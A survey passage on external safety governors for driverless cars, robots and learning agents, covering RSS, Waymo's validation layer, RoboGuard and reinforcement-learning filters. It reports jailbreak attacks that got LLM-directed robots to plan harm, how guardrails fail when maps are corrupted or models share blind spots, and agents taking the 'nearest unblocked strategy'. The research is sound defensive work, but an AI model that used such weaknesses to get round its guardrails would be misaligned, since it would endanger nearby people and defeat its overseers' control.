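A governor that relies on the core controller's picture of the road will repeat the controller's mistakes. If Uber had given a governor only its software's predictions, the governor would have had no reason to act until the last second and a half before the crash, because the software didn't predict until then that Herzberg would be in the car's lane. Volvo's system had its own radar and camera, so Uber's classification errors couldn't affect it.

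However, Uber's sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, and the errors came from the software that interpreted their data. A governor could have used the same sensors if it had processed the raw measurements differently, for example by tracking every moving object without first classifying it. Separate sensors are still valuable because they also protect against sensor faults.

Two sets of sensors will sometimes disagree, and someone has to decide in advance what the car does then. Suppose each system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and gives one false alarm every 10,000 miles, and that their errors are independent:

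| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either system detects a hazard | 1 in 1,000,000 | One every 5,000 miles |
| Brake only if both do | About 1 in 500 | Almost none |

The first rule is much safer for pedestrians but doubles the unwanted braking, which can cause rear-end crashes and led Uber to add its delay. The figure of one in a million also depends on the two systems' errors being independent. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to both systems, perhaps because of dark clothing on an unlit road, the car will miss pedestrians at no less than 100 times the rate in the table.

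### Mobileye's rule for keeping a safe distance

Emergency braking acts only when a crash is close. A governor can also limit the *planner*, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, well before then. The driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed such a limit, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

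They use rules because test driving can't provide enough evidence of safety. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is 1,000 times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and repeat the test after any change to the planning software.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

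or zero if this is negative. The terms are:

- ***v*** and ***w***, the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ***ρ***, the rear car's response time.
- ***a***, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- ***b***, the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- ***B***, the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, or 56 mph. The response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 0.3, 0.6 and 1 times the acceleration due to gravity (*g*). The safe gap is

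12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres,

which the rear car covers in about 1.6 seconds.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within time *ρ* and then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. The planner can check each nearby car separately and apply the strictest limit, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic.

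*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the proof for this rule with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS as the switching rule in a Simplex system, which brakes when the gap becomes unsafe and returns control once the gap is comfortably safe.

### Objections to the rule

The rear car has no information about how hard the front car can brake, so the safe gap depends on an assumption. If the front car is assumed to be able to stop instantly, the gap in the example rises from 40.5 to 72.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that every driver has to make reasonable assumptions about others, and that regulators should decide which ones are reasonable. That decision is partly political because, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out, the line between assertive and aggressive driving in RSS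 depends on what a particular society accepts.

Road conditions affect the safe gap even more than the other car's brakes do. Koopman and colleagues calculate that if the rear car can brake at only 0.05 *g*, as on ice, while the front car has good grip, the gap in the example has to be 695 metres. A car that always kept that gap would be useless on a dry road. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry motorway or hills with patches of ice, each with its own safe gap. The car would switch between categories as conditions change, and could slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it hadn't detected any ice.

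This makes the rule more practical, but the guarantee then depends on the car choosing the right category, which is probabilistic. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded their work and employed one of them, so their assessment isn't fully independent, though it identifies serious problems.

One of those problems is that the formula compares only where the two cars stop. A rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4. If the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time, the formula gives a safe gap of 21.25 metres. But the rear car gains 23.5 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so they collide. The original proof avoids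 this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues add a second condition to cover it.

RSS also needs accurate measurements. A checker that used Uber's tracking data would probably have approved the car's path until it was too late, because the software kept losing track of Herzberg's movement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They say about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate a rate of one fatality per billion hours, but this again depends on the subsystems failing independently.

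### How driverless cars check themselves now

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a neural network to propose trajectories and a separate onboard "validation layer" to verify them, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

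The layer is itself AI-based, so it is harder to verify than a simple backup controller. It may also be less independent than the word "separate" suggests. According to the 2025 article, the model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and one component combines data from the cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). If the validation layer depends on those signals, it could miss the same things as the driver. Waymo doesn't explain how much it depends on them, and neither article reports how often the layer intervenes or makes errors.

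Other companies, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into steering commands. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Waymo's head of onboard software said that such systems alone couldn't meet the company's safety standard. The article notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo over newer rivals.

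The best outside evidence concerns the cars as a whole. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

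Waymo's own figure is higher, at 82% fewer crashes with injuries (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The two figures don't conflict, because they measure different kinds of crash. Neither shows how much the validation layer contributes, since a very good learned driver with a useless check could produce the same numbers.

Regulators' records show that the whole system, including the layer, allows some violations. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behavior around stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had already issued a software fix for cars that drove past buses whose red lights were flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall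 query* reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways the same month. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo issued two recalls days later (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals.

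These failures differ from the ones RSS addresses. A check on following distance needs only positions, speeds and some assumptions about braking. The governor has to recognise a lane closure or a police officer's signal before it can enforce it, and Waymo's August article had given police hand signals as an example of something its newer AI models help the car understand.

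## Guardrails for robots directed by language models

A Waymo car has to recognise a police officer's hand signal before any check can enforce it. Robots directed by language models face this problem with almost every order. They can be told to "tidy the living room" or "bring me something to open this box", and nobody can list in advance every order or object they will encounter. Harm also depends on what the objects are and who is nearby. A robot can hand a knife to a cook as ordinary help, but the same slow, gentle movement is dangerous if the recipient is a small child.

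A language model can act as a planner that turns an order into a list of ready-made skills, such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the bottle". A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A *guardrail* is a governor placed between either kind of model and the robot.

Kim and colleagues separate *action safety*, such as avoiding collisions, from *decision safety*, which means choosing actions that make sense in context. Putting a soft toy on a hot stove is a bad decision even though it breaks no limit on speed or distance. They add *human-centred safety*, which concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy.

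### How RoboGuard checks a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail for planners. An engineer sets it up with a description of the robot's skills and a few general rules. In the paper's tests, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. As it works, the robot builds a map of the places it can go and the objects it has detected.

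Suppose the map shows a corridor and a workshop with a chemical spill, and a user asks the robot to inspect a shelf in the workshop. The check goes like this:

1. A language model separate from the planner takes in the rules, the skills and the map. The group call it the *root-of-trust* model, and it never receives the user's words. It works out step by step how each rule applies here, and links the rule about hazards to the spill.
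2. It writes the result as a temporal-logic formula about the robot's possible actions, in this case "always not go to workshop". RoboGuard joins the formulas for all the rules with "and".
3. Ordinary software turns the combined formula into an automaton, like the one that tracked permission to enter the server room.
4. The planner proposes "go to corridor, go to workshop, inspect shelf". The software runs these steps through the automaton, and the second step breaks the formula.
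5. Had the plan passed, the robot would have received it unchanged. Because it fails, RoboGuard returns the safety formula instead of the plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues say this procedure follows the proposed plan as far as safety allows. But the algorithm they published for RoboGuard doesn't really repair unsafe plans. It either passes the whole plan or discards it, so one forbidden step in a ten-step plan means the nine harmless steps are discarded too. If a formula only forbids actions, the robot can obey it by standing still.

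The planner revises its plan as the map grows, and RoboGuard checks each new version. In one test on a real robot, the planner was ordered to find a person and run into them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard generated a new constraint and blocked the approach.

The group prove that whatever RoboGuard passes on will satisfy the formula. The proof covers only steps 3 to 5. If the language model misses the spill in step 2, the software will enforce a formula that lets the robot into the workshop.

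### RoboGuard under attack

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often *jailbreak* them, getting past this training by disguising what they want. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. They used ten wordings of each in three types of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. The planner and the root-of-trust model were both GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

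| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request disguised with a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated search for a wording that fools the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated search against the guarded robot | n/a | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the robot's map | n/a | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to RoboGuard's formulas | n/a | 3.8% |
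| The same, with access to both | n/a | 5.2% |

RoboGuard cut the number of unsafe plans from about 194 in 210 trials to about 5 when tested against the automated search. An attacker with inside information succeeds more often, and may also be able to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 66% of the time.

The failures came from the first stage, when the language model left out a constraint or wrote a poor one. Some cases needed complicated rules about timing, and others depended on subtle meanings, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Making the model reason step by step greatly reduced the failures. In tests in the office building, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against the full system, 12.8% when the model wrote its formulas without reasoning first, and 25.7% when its output was also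 more random.

RoboGuard let the robot complete all the safe tasks, but there were only ten, and they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. A harder test would include a request for a hammer to hang a picture, since a guardrail strict enough to prevent every misuse of a hammer might refuse it.

The group also ran 35 attack prompts on a real wheeled robot. All of them worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it. With so few trials, the true success rate of attacks against RoboGuard could be as high as 8% (95% confidence), so this result is consistent with the simulations.

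### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language, in the tradition of Asimov's three laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes software that generates such rules, tailors them to a particular environment and amends them automatically. Amending the rules can bring judgements based on them closer to people's, whether a person or a machine wrote the original rules.

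To measure this, the project created ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about whether a situation or action is safe. Some questions use images, and others draw on real injury reports. The score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgements (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025).

A constitution is only a text, so whether it works as an external governor depends on how engineers use it. AutoRT, an earlier system for assigning tasks to many robots, used a constitution as a guardrail. Qin and colleagues report that a separate language model screened each proposed task against it. Google DeepMind also put safety judgement inside the core controller by training its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which reason about physical scenes, on examples from the ASIMOV data. This training makes the benchmark scores weaker evidence of safety, because a model can do well on the kinds of question it has seen and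 still miss a new danger in someone's kitchen.

The benchmark has changed twice since. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added computer-generated videos, tasks involving physical limits and more examples of the rarer kinds of injury. On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic alongside Gemini Robotics 2. ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model that directs a robot coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty, which is closer to a robot's real work than answering questions about a picture.

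Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls that model its safest yet and reports "significant gains" on two benchmarks, one for following safety instructions and one for human proximity. These gains don't show how often the model still fails, which someone standing next to the robot would need to know. Google DeepMind is more cautious in its terms for the previous version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, where it tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport.

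### What "non-bypassable" means

Kim and colleagues argue that training a model to be safe can't replace a guardrail, because without one nothing stops a bad decision from reaching the motors. They define a modular guardrail as a "non-bypassable, execution-time safety architecture". Every perception, plan and command that affects what the robot does must pass through it before reaching the hardware. "Non-bypassable" describes how engineers connect the guardrail, so RoboGuard is non-bypassable if the planner has no other route to the motors, even though it approves a few dangerous plans.

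Their design has two gates. A *decision gate* screens plans, much as RoboGuard does, and an *action gate* limits the commands that carry them out. They argue that neither is enough alone, since a physical limit can't detect bad intentions and a sensible plan can still end in a collision. They support this with worked examples rather than experiments.

In one example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. In Kim and colleagues' design, the guardrail converts the danger into a minimum distance. The action gate keeps the robot 1 metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3 metres, slows it and sends it to put the pan down somewhere farther away. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand.

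The gate could use the control barrier function described earlier for a robot arm, with a gain of 1 per second. If the child stood still 1.5 metres away, an empty-handed robot could approach at up to 1.2 metres per second, but a robot carrying the hot pan could approach at only 0.5. At 0.8 metres, the empty-handed robot could still approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, while the one with the pan would have to back away at 0.2 or more. If the guardrail failed to recognise that the pan was hot, the gate would still keep the robot 0.3 metres from the child, which would prevent a collision but perhaps not a burn.

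An action gate of this kind is especially useful for a vision-language-action model, which may produce no written plan for a decision gate to check. The action gate needs only the model's movement commands and the positions of people and objects. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their governor, which approves named skills one at a time, may not fit such models. They suggest limiting the speed of the robot's hand or the area it can reach.

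*Gemini Robotics 1.5* is a vision-language-action model with a layer of this sort. Its designers combine the model's own reasoning about safety with low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, that operate "when needed". If the model decides when they are needed, it could mistakenly leave them off. A collision-avoidance system that checks every command would meet Kim and colleagues' definition.

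### Monitoring the robot while it acts

A plan can be safe when the guardrail approves it and become dangerous a few seconds later, for example because someone walks in. Qin and colleagues' governor therefore keeps monitoring the robot after approving an action, and can pause it, return it to a safe position or call a human. They compared it in simulation with simplified imitations of AutoRT's constitution and RoboGuard:

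| Governor | Unauthorised actions stopped | Violations detected during an action | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| AutoRT imitation | 96% | 0% | 32% |
| RoboGuard imitation | 96% | 0% | 38% |
| Qin and colleagues' governor | 96% | 61% | 91% |

All three governors used the same basic checks before an action, which explains their identical scores in the table's first column. The two imitations detected nothing during actions because the group built them without monitoring. The RoboGuard imitation also replaced the original's language model and formulas with two rounds of fixed checks, whereas the real RoboGuard writes new constraints when the map changes. The table therefore provides little evidence of how RoboGuard itself would have performed.

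Even the 61% figure largely reflects an assumption. The simulation decided by chance whether the governor detected each violation, using probabilities that the group had set for four operating modes and that averaged 60%. When the group raised the setting to its maximum, detection rose to 96%. They warn that a more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms, which this test didn't measure.

The governor detected only 25% of cases in which a person came too close, because it responded to nearby people in just one of the four modes, the one for spaces shared with humans. A robot set to a different mode would ignore a person who walked in unexpectedly. In a real building, this protection should probably stay on in every mode, even if it causes some unnecessary stops.

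*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) proposes the same kind of continuing supervision for chat models, because a conversation can go wrong gradually even when each reply seems acceptable. In its *Grounded Observer* framework, one model proposes replies and a second checks them against rules for the whole conversation. The system can then block a reply, generate a new one or redirect the conversation. The researchers used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming tense situations in schools. They don't claim absolute guarantees, because a system can't measure a person's state of mind precisely and social norms are hard to write as rules.

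### A shield that stopped the robot from working

Qin and colleagues also prove that no action can avoid their governor's checks. The proof assumes that engineers have connected the software so that the robot accepts commands only from the governor. Another paper from the group shows how far the code can depart from the design.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system whose skills improve through retraining while a safety layer screens every action. The design also gives this layer time limits, error recovery and a way to switch to another skill, but the released code has none of these. It only applies four limits to the robot's movements: a speed cap, a workspace boundary, a forbidden zone and a "force limit" that never measures force and works as a second speed limit. The layer didn't run during training because the code that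 created the training environments never connected it.

The group tested the layer on six simulated tasks by injecting unsafe commands. It reduced violations by 98% to 100% on the five tasks with one arm, but the robot completed no tasks with the layer on. The forbidden zone was a 10-centimetre square in the middle of the area where the arm had to work, and an 8-centimetre margin on each side widened it to 26 centimetres. Whenever the arm entered this zone, the layer replaced its entire command with zeros. This happened on 75% to 100% of steps, depending on the task, so the arm barely moved and therefore committed few violations.

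The drop in completed tasks is weak evidence that the layer was paralysing the robot. Even without the layer, the robot never succeeded at five of the six tasks, in four cases because it was using untrained skills. On the sixth, it succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts without the layer and in none with it. The discarded commands are much clearer evidence. The sixth task used two arms, and the layer removed only 35% of violations there because it monitored only one arm.

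Qin and colleagues report that their original test recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not completed tasks, so a shield that stopped the robot could score perfectly. They suggest checking that a shield permits at least one movement known to be safe and useful, and that it receives the robot's true position. An earlier version of the test failed the second check because the shield always received zeros for the arm's position.

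Retraining a skill creates a further risk because the new version may behave in ways that the guardrail's rules don't cover. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which installing every new version without checks led to unsafe activations in 60% of cases by the final round. Staged checks prevented all of them but lowered task success from 73% to 67%.

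### Can a language model guard another language model?

A guardrail that uses a language model may have the same weaknesses as the model it guards. RoboGuard is an extreme case, because GPT-4o was both the guardrail's model and the model it guarded. Kim and colleagues accept this objection and recommend that a guardrail share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. But they concede that even models from different companies may fail in the same situations, because their data and design choices may overlap.

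RoboGuard's results partly answer this objection. When GPT-4o was the planner, 92% of the automated attacks succeeded. When the same model was used as a guard, it helped stop nearly all the resulting plans. The main difference was that the planner received the attacker's words, while the guard received only the rules, the skills and the map. Withholding the user's words from a guardrail can therefore protect it well against jailbreaking, even if it uses the same model as the planner.

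RoboGuard does not protect against errors in the map it shares with the planner. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail, and that preventing this requires separate safeguards for the robot's perception. A guardrail could have its own sensors, just as Volvo's emergency brake had its own radar and camera.

Isolation also doesn't help when both copies of a model miss the same danger. The attack results contain weak evidence of this. Under the automated search, about 1 in 40 of the planner's unsafe plans got past RoboGuard (2.3% out of 92.3%). With plain requests, about 1 in 6 did (0.2% out of 1.3%). A plain request probably produces an unsafe plan only when the planner fails to detect the danger, and a second copy of the same model may well miss it too. However, the plain-request test produced only about three unsafe plans in 210 trials,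 so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Another advantage of RoboGuard over a model that only answers "safe" or "unsafe" is that it writes down its constraints. An engineer could read the formulas for a building before the robot starts work and add any that are missing. This is less useful when the robot keeps discovering new objects, since nobody will be there to review each new formula.

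Engineers can also put a simpler governor, such as a speed limit or a control barrier function, underneath the language model. It doesn't process language, so clever wording can't prevent it from stopping the arm. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The simpler governor is also faster, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it should make the robot move more cautiously while a language model is still checking the plan.

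A physical filter works well for preventing collisions but much less well for preventing harm that depends on meaning. Suppose a care robot brings a patient someone else's tablets. It moves slowly, touches nobody and stays out of every forbidden zone, so the filter would not intervene. Only a guardrail that can read the label and identify the patient could stop the robot, and that guardrail would probably rely on the same kind of model that made the mistake.

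## Outside restriction compared with learned goals

A guardrail based on a language model and a collision-avoidance system based on a terrain map are both external governors, but they provide very different kinds of protection. The table compares the eight cases.

| Governor | What it observes | How it acts | Model it needs | What it guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt | Facts from its own sensors | Rewards or penalizes a learner | None of the robot or its surroundings | No guarantee of obedience | Small simulated worlds and games |
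| Ethical governor for a drone | The proposed attack, sensor data and mission orders | Permits, changes or suppresses the attack | Written rules and estimates of damage | The attack passes the written rules, if the sensor data are right | A few simulated scenarios, no error rates |
| Consequence engine | Positions of the robot, people and known hazards | Limits the controller to the best-scoring actions | A simulator of the robot and people | In some versions, correct choices given the robot's beliefs | Dozens of runs with small robots, proofs for a small grid |
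| Shield | The state of the world, or every state it could be in | Blocks or replaces actions | A cautious model of what each action could lead to | No violations, if the model is right | Proofs, games and grid worlds |
| Auto GCAS | The aircraft's position and motion | Takes over and pulls up | A terrain map and a predicted escape path | No formal guarantee | 1,670 test pull-ups without a failure, at least 12 pilots saved |
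| Robot-arm monitors and filters | Where people are, and sometimes how they move | Slows, stops or steers the arm | Stopping distances, and for filters the arm's dynamics | A minimum distance, if the measurements and model are right | Safety standards for monitors, laboratory tests for filters |
| Emergency brakes and planner checks in cars | Nearby road users | Brakes, or limits the planned path | Assumptions about how others move and brake | None for the brake; for RSS, no rear-end collision under its assumptions | Simulations and track tests for the brake, proofs for RSS |
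| Guardrails for language models | The plan and the robot's map, or its movement commands | Rejects plans or limits movements | A language model's reading of the rules | The plan satisfies the formula, which may itself be wrong | Simulated attacks, and 35 on a real robot |

Of these, only the restraining bolt works purely by changing what the agent learns to do. The others can restrict a finished controller without changing its goals. A few studies have tried both approaches on the same task.

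### Pac-Man and the ban on eating ghosts

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a *normative supervisor*, a governor that removes actions that would break a set of norms. Before each move, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms into a logic of duties in which rules can have exceptions. A theorem prover then works out which actions the norms forbid. If they forbid every action, the supervisor recommends the ones that break the norms least.

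Here the prover has to derive the ban on eating blue ghosts from three norms: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person isn't benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Real rules often depend on definitions in the same way. A driver who turns right at a red light breaks the rule against proceeding only because turning right counts as proceeding.

The same supervisor can also train the agent by letting it take any action and penalizing it whenever the prover finds that the action was forbidden. The agent learns one set of values for its score and another for compliance. One learning method combines the two in a weighted sum, and another picks the highest-scoring action among those that are best for compliance. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best, because doubling it doubles every compliance value and leaves their order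 the same. But the first method still requires someone to choose the weight, which has much the same effect as the size of a penalty.

The game used a 5 × 3 grid with 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost that moved at random. Pac-Man earned 500 points for clearing the grid and lost 500 if the ghost caught it. After eating the power pellet, it could eat the ghost for 200 points. The agents trained for 9,000 games, then played 1,000 test games. The two learning methods gave identical results, so they share a row.

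| Treatment | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.851 | 68.5% | 442 |
| Supervisor blocks forbidden actions | 0 | 46.6% | 25 |
| Agent learns from penalties | 0.142 | 82.0% | 434 |
| Both | 0.001 | 86.3% | 448 |

On its own, the supervisor enforced the ban perfectly but made Pac-Man play much worse. The agent had learned without the ban that a frightened ghost is worth 200 points, so it kept heading for the ghost, and the supervisor stopped it only when it got there. It then took whichever permitted move its learned values rated highest. It probably often stayed close to the ghost until the ghost could eat it again. Neufeld compares this to a car whose route crosses private property. A car that learns only at the gate that it may not enter has to turn back, whereas one that already knew the rule would have chosen another route from the start.

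Learning the norm avoided this drawback, and Pac-Man even won more often than with no ban, perhaps because chasing a ghost is risky. But it still ate a ghost about once every seven games. Combining learning with the supervisor worked best, because the learned values usually kept Pac-Man away from the ghost and the supervisor stopped the remaining attempts. Pac-Man then ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when the two collided just as Pac-Man swallowed the power pellet.

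Another result in the same paper is a reason not to read too much into the figure of 46.6%. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent with no ban won 90.8% of its games and the agent with only the supervisor won 91.1%. The supervised agent's score fell by 330 points, almost exactly the value of the ghosts it no longer ate, so filtering did it no other harm, possibly because a blocked agent has more places to go in a larger maze. The agent that learned the norm won 91.9% and the combination won 90.4%, so chance could explain the differences among all four win rates.

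The supervised agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games in this maze, compared with 34 for the agent that learned the norm. Neufeld suggests that the supervised agent sometimes got trapped between two frightened ghosts and had to eat one, while the other agent had learned to avoid such traps. That is plausible, but the difference could also be chance. The learning method that puts compliance strictly first failed completely in this maze. Pac-Man stayed where it started, because it couldn't break a norm there.

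A toy game like this can show that an effect exists and help explain it. A warehouse operator can't use it to predict how much a filter would slow down a robot, and even within Pac-Man the two mazes produced opposite results. The game's software also supplied the supervisor with perfectly accurate facts. Neufeld and colleagues note that most methods for teaching norms still suit only environments with modest numbers of states.

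### Training with the filter or adding it later

On the small grid, the supervised Pac-Man had trained without its supervisor. Engineers can avoid this mismatch by switching the governor on during training, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained with such a filter may come to rely on it. It also warns that a policy given the filter only after training may never learn to act safely.

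In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured both effects with a small drone that had to fly a figure of eight without leaving a permitted area. In one version of the training, a predictive safety filter corrected the drone's actions, the drone was penalized in proportion to each correction, and every run started from a state the filter could keep safe. The other versions trained the drone without the filter and added it afterwards.

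On a real drone, the policy trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of a possible 375. A policy trained without the filter, which was added only afterwards, scored 263.5 because it kept pushing against the limits and flew jerkily. A third policy, also trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking the limits, scored 311.7, which is over 90% of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the drone some information about the limits during training, and the filter itself added little to the score.

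The filter did make training much safer. In simulation, the drone broke a limit in 0.2% of training steps with the filter and in 67% to 83% without it. With the filter, the drone also passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with neither filter nor penalty. Each step took five times as long to compute with the filter, so the total computing time would have roughly doubled. The extra computing is worthwhile for a real drone that might crash, but not for a simulated one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) also reports faster learning for a drifting car, with fewer corrections as training went on.

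The policies trained with the filter depended on it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed it in simulation, the best policy's score dropped from 214.1 to 31.2. A policy with a penalty ten times as large kept its score of 210.7 without the filter but broke the limits. They conclude that the filter should stay on.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, instead aimed to train a robot with a filter so that it could later work without one, because humanoids have little spare computing power and noisy sensors. Their filter uses a control barrier function, and the training penalty grows with the size of the filter's correction. They tested each policy in 1,000 simulated rooms with obstacles and counted a run as a success if the agent reached its goal without hitting anything.

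| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter alone | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty alone | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

An agent trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent that had never had one. It had never hit an obstacle, so it had no reason to learn to steer around one. Adding the penalty fixed most of this problem, much as gradually switching off a shield did in Carr and colleagues' grid worlds. A real humanoid robot trained with both the filter and the penalty walked around obstacles and climbed 30-centimetre steps with no filter running.

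Still, even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. *HULK* (2026), which also trains a humanoid with a filter and then removes it, acknowledges that the filter's guarantee doesn't carry over to the finished policy. Yang and colleagues don't report what happens when an agent trains without a filter and gets one later, so their results are better evidence about removing a filter than about adding one.

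### Must a filter cost performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not make an agent worse at its task in the long run. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which stops every action that leads out of the largest possible safe set and changes nothing else. The agent must start inside that set, and the same filter must run during and after training.

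Let *V* be the value of the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter doesn't change safe actions, so this policy works the same with the filter on, and the best result with the filter is at least *V*. Any policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter, so the best result is also at most *V*. If training gets within ε of that result, the policy and filter together are worth at least *V* − ε in the real world.

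This result is stronger than the earlier one for shields, which guaranteed only the best policy that a particular shield allows. It is consistent with the results on the small Pac-Man grid, because the supervised agent there had trained without its supervisor. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will do as well as one with no safety rule.

Real filters also block some safe actions, and if the best safe policy needs one of those, performance falls. Oh and colleagues used neural networks to approximate a perfect filter for a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal and circling a track. One version simulated a stop before allowing each action, and the car never broke a rule in five training runs per task. It ended up performing at least as well as a learner with no filter. A version that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred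 without a filter. These tasks are favourable to filters because the car can always make itself safe by stopping.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Training with a filter can teach an agent to work within a limit, but it leaves the agent's original goal in place. If that goal favours a harmful action and a rule blocks it, the agent moves to the next-best action by its own standards. This will often be a close variant that does much the same harm, because similar actions tend to have similar results. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem "nearest unblocked strategy".

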